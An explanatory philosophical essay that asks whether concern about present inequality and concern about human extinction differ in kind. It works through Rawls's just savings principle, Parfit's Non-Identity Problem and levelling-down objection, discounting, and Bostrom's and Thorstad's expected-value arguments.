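# Present Inequality and Human Extinction: Are They Different Kinds of Concern?

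## The two concerns and what a difference in kind would be

Of the world's large problems, some people worry most about inequality, meaning social, economic and political arrangements that persistently give some people far less wealth, power or standing than others. Others worry most about human extinction, whether through nuclear war, a pandemic or, in much recent writing, artificial intelligence. Philosophers have written about both since at least the 1970s, and in recent years researchers and campaigners have argued over which should guide work on AI. People often describe inequality as a concern about existing systems and extinction as a concern about future generations. Whether that is right depends on what each side fears and on what makes two concerns differ in kind, not just in size or date.

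### What each side fears

The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* measures present inequality. The richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth, and the poorest half own 2%. Fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as that poorest half. After adjusting for price differences, average education spending per child is about €220 in sub-Saharan Africa and €9,020 in North America and Oceania, more than forty times as much.

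The researchers also worry that inequality perpetuates itself. The richest tenth give most of the political donations in France and South Korea, working-class voters are now spread across parties, and the coalitions that once voted for redistribution have broken up. The people they worry about are mostly alive now, though they add that the gap in schooling shapes life chances "across generations". They want progressive taxes, including a minimum tax on the very richest that could raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of global GDP, more public money for schools and health care, and a financial system that no longer lets rich countries borrow cheaply at the expense of poor ones.

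Moral concern about inequality often rests on fairness and on a form of social insurance, according to *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025). The insurance argument goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know what talents or family they would be born with. They would have reason to want protection in case they were born disadvantaged. The World Inequality Lab also gives other reasons, including the stability of democracies and the resilience of economies. These reasons concern inequality's effects, and someone could accept them without thinking inequality unfair.

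Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the extinction concern in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He wrote that estimates of a 10 to 20% risk of existential catastrophe (a wider category than extinction, defined below) this century were fairly typical, but admitted that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. He most fears the loss of everything that might have come afterwards. As a rule of thumb, he proposes that people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should make it as likely as possible that no such catastrophe occurs.

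Some people who fear extinction are worried about the near future. In 2023 AI researchers and company executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Volunteers who helped gather the signatures explained in Time that many signatories feared that powerful AI systems nobody could control could arrive in this decade or the coming ones. People who fear this are afraid partly for people they know.

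It is easier to see that extinction would be bad than to say why. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time, even if humanity survives. The difference seems to be that others will then outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of how many flourishing lives could follow. Others appeal to a duty to conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Still others doubt that extinction would be regrettable at all, for instance because of what humans do to animals.

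### Two contrasts in one claim

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) come close to the claim in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They write that what is at stake is whether people govern the systems they are already building in ways that expand freedom and justice, not whether humanity survives some abstract future intelligence. By "systems" they mainly mean AI systems, whereas the broader claim refers to social and economic orders. They also say that they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept that future individuals matter.

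The other half of the claim often comes from critics too. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Atuire, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues (2024) connect warnings about AI and extinction with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. As they describe it, longtermists focus on future generations because there could be so many of them.

The contrast between "existing systems" and "future generations" combines two distinctions, one between present and future and the other between arrangements and people. These distinctions are independent. A person can worry about a system that does not exist yet, such as a surveillance state that some government might build in 2040, or about people alive now, such as those in hospital tonight.

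Here, two concerns differ in kind if they are about different things or give different types of reason. An earthquake that kills ten people and one that kills ten thousand differ in size. Losing €500 to a thief and losing €500 to a storm differ in kind, because only the thief has wronged somebody.

Four questions, then, can test the claim:

- When does the harm fall?
- On whom does it fall?
- What does it harm: institutions and the relations between people, or lives and survival?
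- What type of moral reason does it give?

When a harm occurs and who suffers it are easy to confuse. A girl born this year who dies in a catastrophe at eighty is a present person who will suffer a future harm. The date alone cannot make a difference in kind, because the definition rules that out. The identity of the victims might, if people who do not yet exist have a weaker or different kind of claim on the living. Philosophers disagree about whether they do.

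### A caste order and an asteroid

Imagine a country with a caste system that will last another 500 years. Birth determines what work people may do, whom they may marry and what they may own. Now imagine an asteroid that will strike the Earth in five years and kill everyone.

Suppose for simplicity that the population stays constant and that everyone lives to 75 unless a catastrophe kills them. Over 500 years, the caste order would include everyone alive at its start, plus between six and seven more populations of the same size. If the castes keep their proportions, about 87% of the people it holds down do not exist yet. By contrast, about 93% of the people the asteroid would kill are alive today, and the other 7% would be children born in the next five years.

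| | Caste order lasting 500 years | Asteroid due in five |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm falls | From now on, for 500 years | In five years |
| On whom | Mostly people not yet born | Mostly people now alive |
| What it harms | Relations between people, through an institution that ranks them | Lives, and the survival of humanity |
| Type of moral reason | Fairness: some people keep others down | Rescue: everyone will die unless someone acts |

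So an existing system can do most of its harm to future generations, and extinction can be mainly a danger to the living. With different dates, the reverse is true. An asteroid due in 500 years would kill nobody now alive, while nearly all the victims of a caste order that will end in five years are already alive. Changing the dates doesn't change what each one harms or the type of reason involved.

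Part of the harm in a caste order also can't be seen by looking at a single generation. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) gives an example with two generations. Under one policy, both generations are rich or both are poor. Under another, their wealth levels are independent, so the children of the poor may do well. If each generation has the same chance of wealth under both policies, no one could tell the policies apart by surveying one generation. In a caste order, there is a gap between groups, and people inherit their place on one side of it. Anyone who objects to that inheritance is already objecting to something that happens between generations.

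Both cases are invented, and they show only that the two contrasts need not go together. Whether actual inequalities last for centuries is a question for historians and economists, and nobody knows when human extinction would happen. The asteroid is also a natural danger, whereas Bostrom expects human activity to cause the great bulk of the risk in the foreseeable future. This difference matters because if a government or company knowingly exposes everyone else to a chance of death, those people may have a complaint about fairness as well as a need for rescue, and the last row of the table would need rewriting.

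### What extinction takes away

The asteroid kills everyone, and it leaves a world in which nobody exists. These are separate things to regret. The philosopher Émile Torres calls the event of dying out Going Extinct, and the state of having died out Being Extinct. If everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would reach the same empty state without anyone being killed. Someone who objects only to the suffering and early death involved in dying out need not object to that, but someone who thinks the empty state is itself a loss would object to it however it came about.

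Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives, at least for a time, but stagnates, reaches a badly flawed future, or reaches a good one and later ruins it. A stable world regime that permanently blocked technological change would be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. The 500-year caste order would not qualify because it ends, but a permanent one might. Writers on AI have recently discussed that possibility as "lock-in".

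Bostrom ranks risks by scope, severity and probability. The caste order could at most be "trans-generational" in scope, affecting humanity for numerous generations, and only if it spread far beyond one country. The asteroid is "pan-generational", affecting all or almost all generations to come, and its severity is "crushing". By these measures, the two concerns differ in size rather than in kind. Loi and colleagues reject putting both on the same scale. They argue that moral worth in Kant's sense does not add up to a quantity that can outweigh duties to people now, and that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. If they are right, no position on such a scale captures what is wrong with caste. Bostrom presents the assumption that the value of lives adds up as a simplified version of one class of moral theories, and he does not try to settle the dispute between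 those theories and their rivals.

### Who counts, and from when

How bad the empty state is depends on whether it counts as a loss that people who could have existed never do. Greaves surveys the rival answers in *Population axiology*. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, which is the size of the population multiplied by its average wellbeing. On this view, adding one happy child improves the world if everyone else's wellbeing stays the same.

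Many people resist this. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so a couple who decide against having a happy child make nothing worse. One version of this view counts only people alive today. It implies that blissful lives and hellish lives for everyone in the year 2200 would be equally good, which Greaves calls obviously absurd. The total view also has an awkward implication, that for any population of excellent lives, some vastly larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Greaves finds serious objections to every theory in her survey.

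The choice between these views affects how bad we judge extinction to be. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, a blog post, discusses whether preventing extinction is like saving 8 billion lives, the number of people now alive, or 625 quadrillion, one estimate of how many people could ever be born. The larger figure is about 78 million times the smaller, but extinction would mean 8 billion deaths even if only the living count.

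The caste order is harder to fit into a strict person-affecting view, because abolishing it would change who marries whom. After some generations, hardly anyone alive would be a person who would have been born under the order. Somebody at the bottom of it in its four-hundredth year could not complain that abolition would have made them better off, since without the order they would never have lived. Derek Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, favoured the view that a change in who exists should not change the moral answer. Anyone who holds a strict person-affecting view will count nearly all of the asteroid's victims as harmed, but will struggle to say the same of most people the caste order oppressed.

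Pure time preference means counting wellbeing for less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a broken leg 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of a broken leg today. Deaths five years from now would keep 95% of their weight, while the total harm of a caste order that did the same amount of harm every year would count for about a fifth of its undiscounted value. Bostrom's framework excludes pure time preference because he assumes that the value of a life of given quality and length does not depend on when it occurs.

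Economists also discount the future because people may not be alive to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models impatience when individuals may die and humanity may die out. In the model, it is better to consume early, before a possible extinction, and this holds for a selfish individual, a dynasty and a planner who maximises social welfare. But a planner who saves less because there may be nobody left to enjoy the savings is discounting for that probability, not for the date itself. The same planner can hold that a pain in 2526, if anyone is there to feel it, matters as much as a pain today.

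## 1971 to 2000: justice within a generation and between generations

### Saving for just institutions

Most of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) concerns how a society should distribute goods among its living members, and people who worry about inequality have drawn on it ever since. The book also sets out a duty to people who do not exist yet, which Rawls called the just savings principle. Under this principle, each generation owes the next enough capital, including skills and knowledge as well as machinery, to establish or maintain just institutions.

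Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, reads Rawls's duty to save as having two phases. While a society is still building just institutions, it must add to its capital, though a poor society should save a smaller share of its output than a rich one because saving hurts it more. Once those institutions are secure, each generation only has to maintain what it received. Rawls did not think justice entitles later generations to be richer than earlier ones, and he denied that a good society needs a high material standard of living.

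The duty to save can hurt the worst-off, whom Rawls most wanted to protect. Within a generation, his difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. If a policy raises two groups from 3 units each to 4 and 6, the inequality is acceptable because the poorer group has gained. But what the poorest give up to save goes to people who will probably be better off than they are, and nobody can pay it back. Rawls still gave saving priority, so a society may not raise the living standards of its poorest members by using up what its successors need for just institutions. He thought it natural for early generations to feel this was unfair, but he also thought they were mistaken.

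Rawls had more trouble explaining why anyone would agree to save. The people choosing rules in his thought experiment don't know which generation they belong to, but they know that they are all contemporaries. Their ancestors have already saved or failed to save, so if they care only about themselves, they lose nothing by refusing to save. In 1971 Rawls dealt with this by assuming that they care about their descendants. Later he had them choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. Steven Wall, in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle*, argues that the reasons for saving count against the difference principle and favour something less egalitarian. Picchio replies that the difference principle rests on reciprocity rather than priority for the badly off, but this leaves unexplained what people living far apart in time could give each other.

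In 1971, a concern for present institutions already included future people whom nobody then alive would meet. It did not obviously extend to preventing extinction, because the just savings principle governs what a generation leaves to its successors but doesn't require it to have any. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, ask who would have been treated unjustly if no later people came to exist. They allow that failing to prevent extinction might be unjust to people alive at the time, but that gives no extra weight to the generations that would never exist.

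### Who can complain about depletion

Even if people come after us, the Non-Identity Problem makes it unclear whether they could complain about how we treated them. Parfit set out this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case about natural resources.

If a community depletes certain resources instead of conserving them, people will live slightly better for about two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The choice also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different child. As these differences spread, eventually nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Parfit asked how many of his readers could truthfully say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

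A woman whose life in the bad centuries is hard but worth living cannot complain that the policy made her worse off, because under the other policy she would never have lived. The same is true of someone born late in the caste order. But a girl at an underfunded school today can say that her government's choice made her worse off, because if it had spent more on the school, she would still exist and would be better educated.

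This seems to give the present poor a stronger kind of claim than future people have. But if policies adopted now affect who is born, it gives no such advantage to the poor of 2400.

Parfit's answer does not rely on the complaint. He holds that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Philosophers who want to keep the complaint have other options, some of which Schmidt and Barrett describe. One is to say that we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below some decent minimum, or in conditions that will violate their rights. Another is to say that we have duties to the people of 2400, whoever they turn out to be, much as an employer might owe safe wiring to whoever has the job in ten years.

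These answers address depletion but not extinction. Parfit's principle compares populations of equal size. A generation that has no children does not bring anyone into existence below any minimum, and a duty to whoever lives in 2400 requires nothing if nobody is alive then. To explain why the end of humanity would be so bad, Parfit needed a separate argument, in which he compared two wars and counted the future lives that extinction would prevent.

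### Poor people now and richer people later

By the 1980s governments faced the same question in practice. *Our Common Future* (1987), the report of a United Nations commission on environment and development led by the Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without making future generations less able to meet their own. The commission gave overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor and claimed that a concern for equity between generations "must logically be extended to equity within each generation".

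The commission's argument works if the reason for leaving future people enough is that they will need it. A claim based on need doesn't depend on when a person lives, so somebody who is hungry in 1987 has the same claim as somebody who will be hungry in 2087. But a person who conserves resources out of loyalty to their own descendants or nation could accept the commission's view on justice between generations and reject its view on justice within a generation.

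The economist Thomas Schelling saw that helping the present poor and protecting future generations could also compete for money. In *Intergenerational Discounting* (1995) he argued that spending on cutting greenhouse gas emissions is more like foreign aid than like saving for one's own retirement, because rich countries would pay for most of it and the main beneficiaries would be the descendants of people in what were then poor countries. Schelling expected those descendants to be much better off than their ancestors. He found it strange to make large sacrifices for them while doing so little for people in the same countries who were already poor.

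Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen noticed the same mismatch but used it differently. *Human Development and Economic Sustainability* (2000) starts from universalism, the idea that everyone, whenever they are born, has an equal claim to the conditions of a worthwhile life. Worrying about future deprivation while ignoring present deprivation violates this principle, because it gives weight only to the claims of people not yet born. Anand and Sen also denied that helping people now always competes with helping people in the future. Educating poor children and improving their health relieves deprivation now and leaves a more productive society to later generations.

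Schelling's argument compares how much good different uses of money do, and it depends on a forecast that future people will be richer. It would fail if climate change made them poorer. Anand and Sen's argument does not depend on that forecast. It shows that present and future deprivation give the same type of reason to act. But it applies only to deprivation, and if humanity went extinct there would be no future people to be deprived.

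### What the discount formula measures

Economists compare benefits to people now and people later with a formula that goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey's work on saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return an investment for the future must earn to be worth making. The first term, δ, is pure time preference. Ramsey thought a positive δ "ethically indefensible", and setting it to zero counts everyone's wellbeing equally, whenever they live. The variable g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people become richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra euro.

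If δ is 0, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%. After 100 years people will be about 7.2 times richer (1.02^100), and an extra euro will do a person about a seventh as much good as it does today. If η were 2, it would do about a fiftieth as much. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year and η were 1, the discount rate would be −1%, and an extra euro in a century would do about 2.7 times as much good as one today.

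When δ is zero, all the discounting rests on the assumption that a euro is worth less to someone who has plenty. The same assumption applies to people living at the same time. Suppose today's poor live on €1,000 a year and today's rich on €20,000, and both groups' incomes grow by 2% a year for a century.

| Who gets the extra euro | Yearly consumption | Value of the euro (today's poor = 1) |
|---|---|---|
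| Today's poor | €1,000 | 1 |
| Poor in 100 years | about €7,200 | about 1/7 |
| Today's rich | €20,000 | 1/20 |
| Rich in 100 years | about €145,000 | about 1/145 |

A euro does seven times as much good for today's poor as for the poor of the next century, as we would expect from Schelling's argument. But it does nearly three times as much good for the future poor as for today's rich. If the rich are paying, they have a reason to help either group before spending the money on themselves. The table also leaves out investment returns. At 2% a year, one euro invested today becomes 7.2 euros in a century, and helping the future poor then does as much good as helping today's. At higher returns, helping the future poor does more good.

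The discount formula is for valuing small changes in what people have, on the assumption that those people exist. Extinction would leave no rich survivors to bear a small loss, so the formula does not show that the loss of people a century from now counts for a seventh of the loss of people today.

The total value of a life rises with wealth, even though each extra euro adds less. When η is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption. If life on €500 a year is only just worth living, a year of life at €10,000 is worth about 3.0 units of wellbeing, and a year at €72,000 about 5.0. An extra euro adds about a seventh as much wellbeing for the richer person, but neither the total view nor a strict person-affecting view supports dividing the loss of that person's life by seven. On the total view, the loss is about two-thirds greater for each year the richer person never lives than for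 each year the poorer person never lives. On a strict person-affecting view, there is no loss, at least when the richer person would never have existed.

Some economists include the chance of extinction in δ, which makes sense for someone planning a bridge, who cannot change that chance. Someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing a nuclear war can change it, so they must value humanity's survival in some other way.

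### Inequality as a wrong in itself

In the Ramsey formula, inequality matters only because a euro benefits the rich less than the poor. Many egalitarians think this leaves out what is wrong with inequality. In *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture given in 1991, Parfit (1995) asked what else might be wrong with it and found that people who call themselves egalitarians hold several quite different views.

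He imagined a divided world, in which two halves of humanity do not know of each other because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half the people have a wellbeing of 100 and half have 200, but everyone could have had 140 instead. Because the numbers measure wellbeing and not money, they already allow for a euro doing more for the poor. Many people think the unequal world is worse, even though its average is higher, at 150 against 140.

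Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, even if the inequality has no further effects. Because this is a claim about outcomes, it can apply to strangers and to people who live centuries apart. On the widest version of the view, it is bad that Inca peasants were worse off than people today.

On the priority view, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, but inequality is not bad in itself. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In his divided world, equality would give each person in the worse-off half 40 more units and take 60 from each person in the better-off half. So someone who holds the priority view will prefer equality only if a unit gained by the worse off counts, on average, for more than one and a half times as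 much as a unit lost by the better off. The view does not fix how much more a gain to the worse off should count.

Deontic egalitarians object to inequality because it is unjust, and they think injustice requires somebody to have done wrong. Nobody has done wrong in the divided world, so deontic egalitarians do not object to its inequality. Their reasons for equality also tend to cover fewer people. Parfit pointed out that on some versions of the view, only those who help to produce goods have a claim to an equal share of them, so future generations have no claim.

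Other egalitarians care about the relations between people. As Schmidt and Barrett describe them, these relational egalitarians oppose domination and subjugation and want people to live as equals. They object to a gap in wealth or wellbeing if it is part of a relation of domination or helps to cause one. Suppose Ada and Ben are both at 140. Ada owns the land, and Ben may not marry or move away without her permission, though she is kind and always gives it. In a second pair, both people are also at 140, but neither has any power over the other. Both pairs total 280 and neither has a gap, so the numbers don't show what is wrong between Ada and Ben.

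A defender of the total view could say that Ben must be worse off than his neighbours, because servility is bad for a person whether or not he feels it. Parfit allowed that someone might think this. Ben's score would then fall to, say, 120, and the total would fall by 20. But the total would fall just as much if an illness had reduced Ben's wellbeing by 20 units, and an illness does not wrong him. Adding up wellbeing can show that a hierarchy does harm, but not why the harm is an injustice.

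Rawls thought that natural facts are neither just nor unjust, but that the way institutions deal with them can be unjust. He condemned caste societies because they build the accidents of birth into their basic structure. On this view, an asteroid that nobody can stop is a disaster but not an injustice. If a government could shelter a tenth of the population and sold the places to the highest bidders, the sale would be unjust, even if the asteroid then missed.

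### Levelling down to nobody

Telic egalitarians, who hold that inequality is in itself bad, face what Parfit named the levelling-down objection. Their view implies that removing inequality makes things better in at least one way, however it is removed. Suppose half the people in a country can see and half are blind. If everyone who could see went blind, the inequality would be gone, but nobody would be better off. Larry Temkin accepts that such a world would be better in one respect, but he does not think anyone should blind the sighted, because equality is not all that matters. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, adds that on the telic view, even pushing everyone below the level of the worst off would count as an improvement in one respect if they all ended up equal.

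The worst off can fall further still, until there is nobody left. Two people are enough to show it:

| | Ada | Ben | Total wellbeing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Equal | 140 | 140 | 280 | 0 |
| Levelled down | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Nobody | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Someone who cared only about the last column would have no reason to prefer two people at 140 to no people at all, and would prefer the empty world to the unequal one. Equality alone therefore cannot explain why extinction would be bad. Mogensen sets out a version of this argument that covers everyone who ever lives. Extinction would stop new inequalities from arising, though it would not undo the bad luck of the Inca peasants. If each new inequality makes the world worse, then as far as equality goes, it would be best if no more people were born.

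Temkin's reply works here too. He and most other telic egalitarians are pluralists who care about wellbeing as well as equality, so they can say that the lives lost matter far more than the inequalities avoided. This is a good answer to the charge that they welcome extinction, but in giving it they concede that their reason to regret extinction comes from wellbeing or some other value, not from equality.

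The levelling-down objection can also cause trouble for people who defend it by saying that levelling down can't be better in any way because it is better for no one, and that an inequality can't be bad if it is bad for no one. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the empty world that followed might be bad for no one either. Anyone who thinks it would still be a loss believes that things can be bad without being bad for a particular person, which is what telic egalitarians believe about inequality. Temkin defends the general point with a different case, in which the worst murderers live better lives than saints. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive, and that it did not need the principle that whatever is bad must be bad for someone.

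Other egalitarians reject the argument's measure of inequality, which adds up the gaps between every pair of people, so more people almost always means more inequality. If 998 people at 20 join a population of two, one at 10 and the other at 20, the sum of the gaps rises from 10 to 9,990. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, divides that sum by the average and by the square of the population. It falls from about 0.17 to 0.0005, which makes the larger population far more equal by that measure. The coefficient is undefined for a world in which nobody has ever lived, because the calculation divides zero by zero.

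One could also keep adding up pairs but count the equal ones as good. The larger population has 999 unequal pairs and 498,501 equal ones, and if equal pairs are good, equality gives us a reason to want a future of equals. Segall (2019), in *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism*, finds this hard to accept because, considering equality alone, the view would favour a huge population of equals with poor lives over a smaller population of equals with excellent ones. Mogensen finds the assumptions behind the original argument credible, at least for anyone who accepts telic egalitarianism.

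It may be simpler to deny that equality is a reason for or against creating people. In 1984 Parfit denied that adding a person whose life is worth living makes an outcome worse in terms of equality, even if that person is worse off than those who already exist. This fits what most egalitarians seem to want. As Huemer observes, they would like some of the benefits of the rich to go to the poor, and they don't typically wish the poor had never existed.

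The priority view avoids levelling down because it does not count a loss that helps nobody as good in any way. It can also count extinction as a loss if the lives that would have followed are good. But Mogensen notes that, on the priority view, the badness of adding a life at −50 outweighs the goodness of adding one at +50. A future with equal numbers of each would therefore be bad on the priority view, although the total view would count it as neutral. Someone who gives priority to the worst off may therefore need more confidence that future lives will go well before wanting humanity to continue for their sake.

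Deontic egalitarians can say that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the worse off, and extinction helps none of them. Relational egalitarians can say that they want people to live as equals, which nobody does in a world without people. It is less clear whether this gives them a reason to want more people. Some philosophers think that earlier generations dominate later ones, because they have unchecked power over the lives of people who cannot respond. If so, there is a relation to object to when we leave our successors a ruined climate, but not when we leave no successors.

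The pluralist reply is harder to make for people who put justice above everything else. Rawls thought an injustice was tolerable only when needed to avoid a greater one. If justice were only the absence of injustice, an end to births would serve it best, and wellbeing could not easily outweigh that. Schmidt and Barrett expect many readers to take this conclusion as a sign that something has gone wrong. But if justice is a good to be maximized, a large country is more just than a small one merely because more people live there, which also seems wrong. Someone who follows Rawls could reject both ideas and take justice to be about how people treat one another, however many there are. An empty world would then be neither just nor unjust. People killed in the extinction might have suffered an injustice, but the reason to want others to live after them would have to be something other than justice.

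## 1984 to 2024: counting future lives against present need

### Two wars

In 1984 Parfit gave a reason to want people to live after us that did not depend on justice. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, because the first war already kills nearly everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for perhaps another billion, so killing the last 1% might prevent almost all of the history that civilisation could have had.

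Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about other people's judgments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his nuclear war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80% dying or from 80% to everyone. The researchers counted people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

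Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. In a fourth, they read that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it didn't die out.

| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
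|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would judge the first step worse. Even when that step kills 80% of people instead of 99%, it causes four times as many deaths as the second, and most of the public judged by the number of deaths. In the sterility version, where nobody died, more British participants found extinction uniquely bad, but the increase among Americans was not statistically significant. Those who still picked the first step may have been thinking of the living, since it leaves four times as many people unable to have children as the second step does.

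The last two versions are harder to interpret. In one, participants read a reminder that came close to stating what Parfit thought they had overlooked. In the other, they had to assume a wonderful future, which pessimists deny we will have. Still, the rise from 50% to 77% among British participants suggests that people care how good the future would be, as we would expect if they are weighing lost lives and not just the end of a species.

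### A hundred million expected lives

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should care far more about whether humanity survives to settle space than about how soon it does. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by more than ten million years.

His 2013 paper has a more modest example, in which humanity never leaves the Earth. If a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years, they will live 10^18 years between them, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Someone who lowers the chance of losing all this by one in 100 million saves, in expectation:

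10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is 100 million expected lives from a change in probability too small for anyone to notice. If the change cost $1 billion, each expected life would cost $10. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) uses this figure for comparison. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $500 billion, so reducing the risk would be the better buy if it cost less than that. Even if bed nets saved a life for $500, the threshold would be $50 billion.

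Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), extended the argument from survival to the general course our descendants will take over millions of years. Beckstead reasoned that saving a life in a rich country might do more for the long run, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. It now seemed more plausible to him that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important than saving one in a poor country.

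In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with natural causes such as asteroids contributing only about one in 10,000. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) stated the general view, which they call strong longtermism. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. As an example, they estimated that efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved.

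This is a claim about which options have the best results. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately that people ought to choose those options when so much is at stake. Even the claim about results needs several premises:

- If humanity gets past the present danger, it will probably last very long and be very numerous.
- Those future lives will be good on the whole, and it is better that people live them than that nobody does.
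- Wellbeing counts the same whenever it occurs.
- Benefits to different people add up, so that enough small ones can outweigh a large one.
- A tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth its size multiplied by its probability.
- Somebody knows how to lower the risk at a reasonable price.

The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same cut in risk saves an expected 80 lives. If wellbeing counts for 1% less with each year of delay, a billion years of human life counts for about as much as one undiscounted century, and the estimate falls from 100 million lives to ten.

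Few people seem to set priorities by multiplying in this way. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. But when another group ranked reducing extinction risk against seven other problems, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

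The researchers then trained some participants in expected-value reasoning for 10 to 15 minutes and told them to apply it. The training did not change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. Participants may have been unable to apply the method beyond the practice cases, or they may have cared more about people suffering now, a possibility Coleman and colleagues admit they did not examine closely. These results do not show whether expected-value reasoning is sound.

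### What it is worth to make one century safer

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives depends on humanity surviving for a billion years. If every century brings a substantial risk of extinction, humanity is very unlikely to last that long, whatever anyone does now. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences, starting from Ord's simple model.

Suppose that each century of human life has the same value v, that each century brings the same chance r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity enjoys the third century only if it survives all three, which has a probability of (1−r)³. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

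v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Those who get through have this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1−r)/r, which together come to v/r. So the action is worth

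fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out, so the gain doesn't depend on r. If f is 10% and r is 20%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, the chance rises from 98% to 98.2% and survival is worth 50v, so the gain is also 0.1v. A 10% cut removes more risk when the risk is higher, but there is also less future to protect.

At ten billion lives per century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives, which would justify spending $5 trillion at GiveWell's cost per life saved. Thorstad accepts that work on these risks may be valuable, even very valuable, but the case for minute reductions no longer holds. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a hundredth of one life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

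Under the same model, Bostrom's estimate falls from 100 million lives to 50. With a population of a billion, v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20% a century, lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million saves 10^−8 × 5 billion, or 50, lives. Thorstad attributes the difference to confusing the risk in one period with the risk over the whole future. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to lower the risk to about two in a million per century, around 100,000 times lower than 20%. So even this small improvement in humanity's long-term chances would require a level of safety nobody has achieved, sustained through centuries that people alive today can hardly influence.

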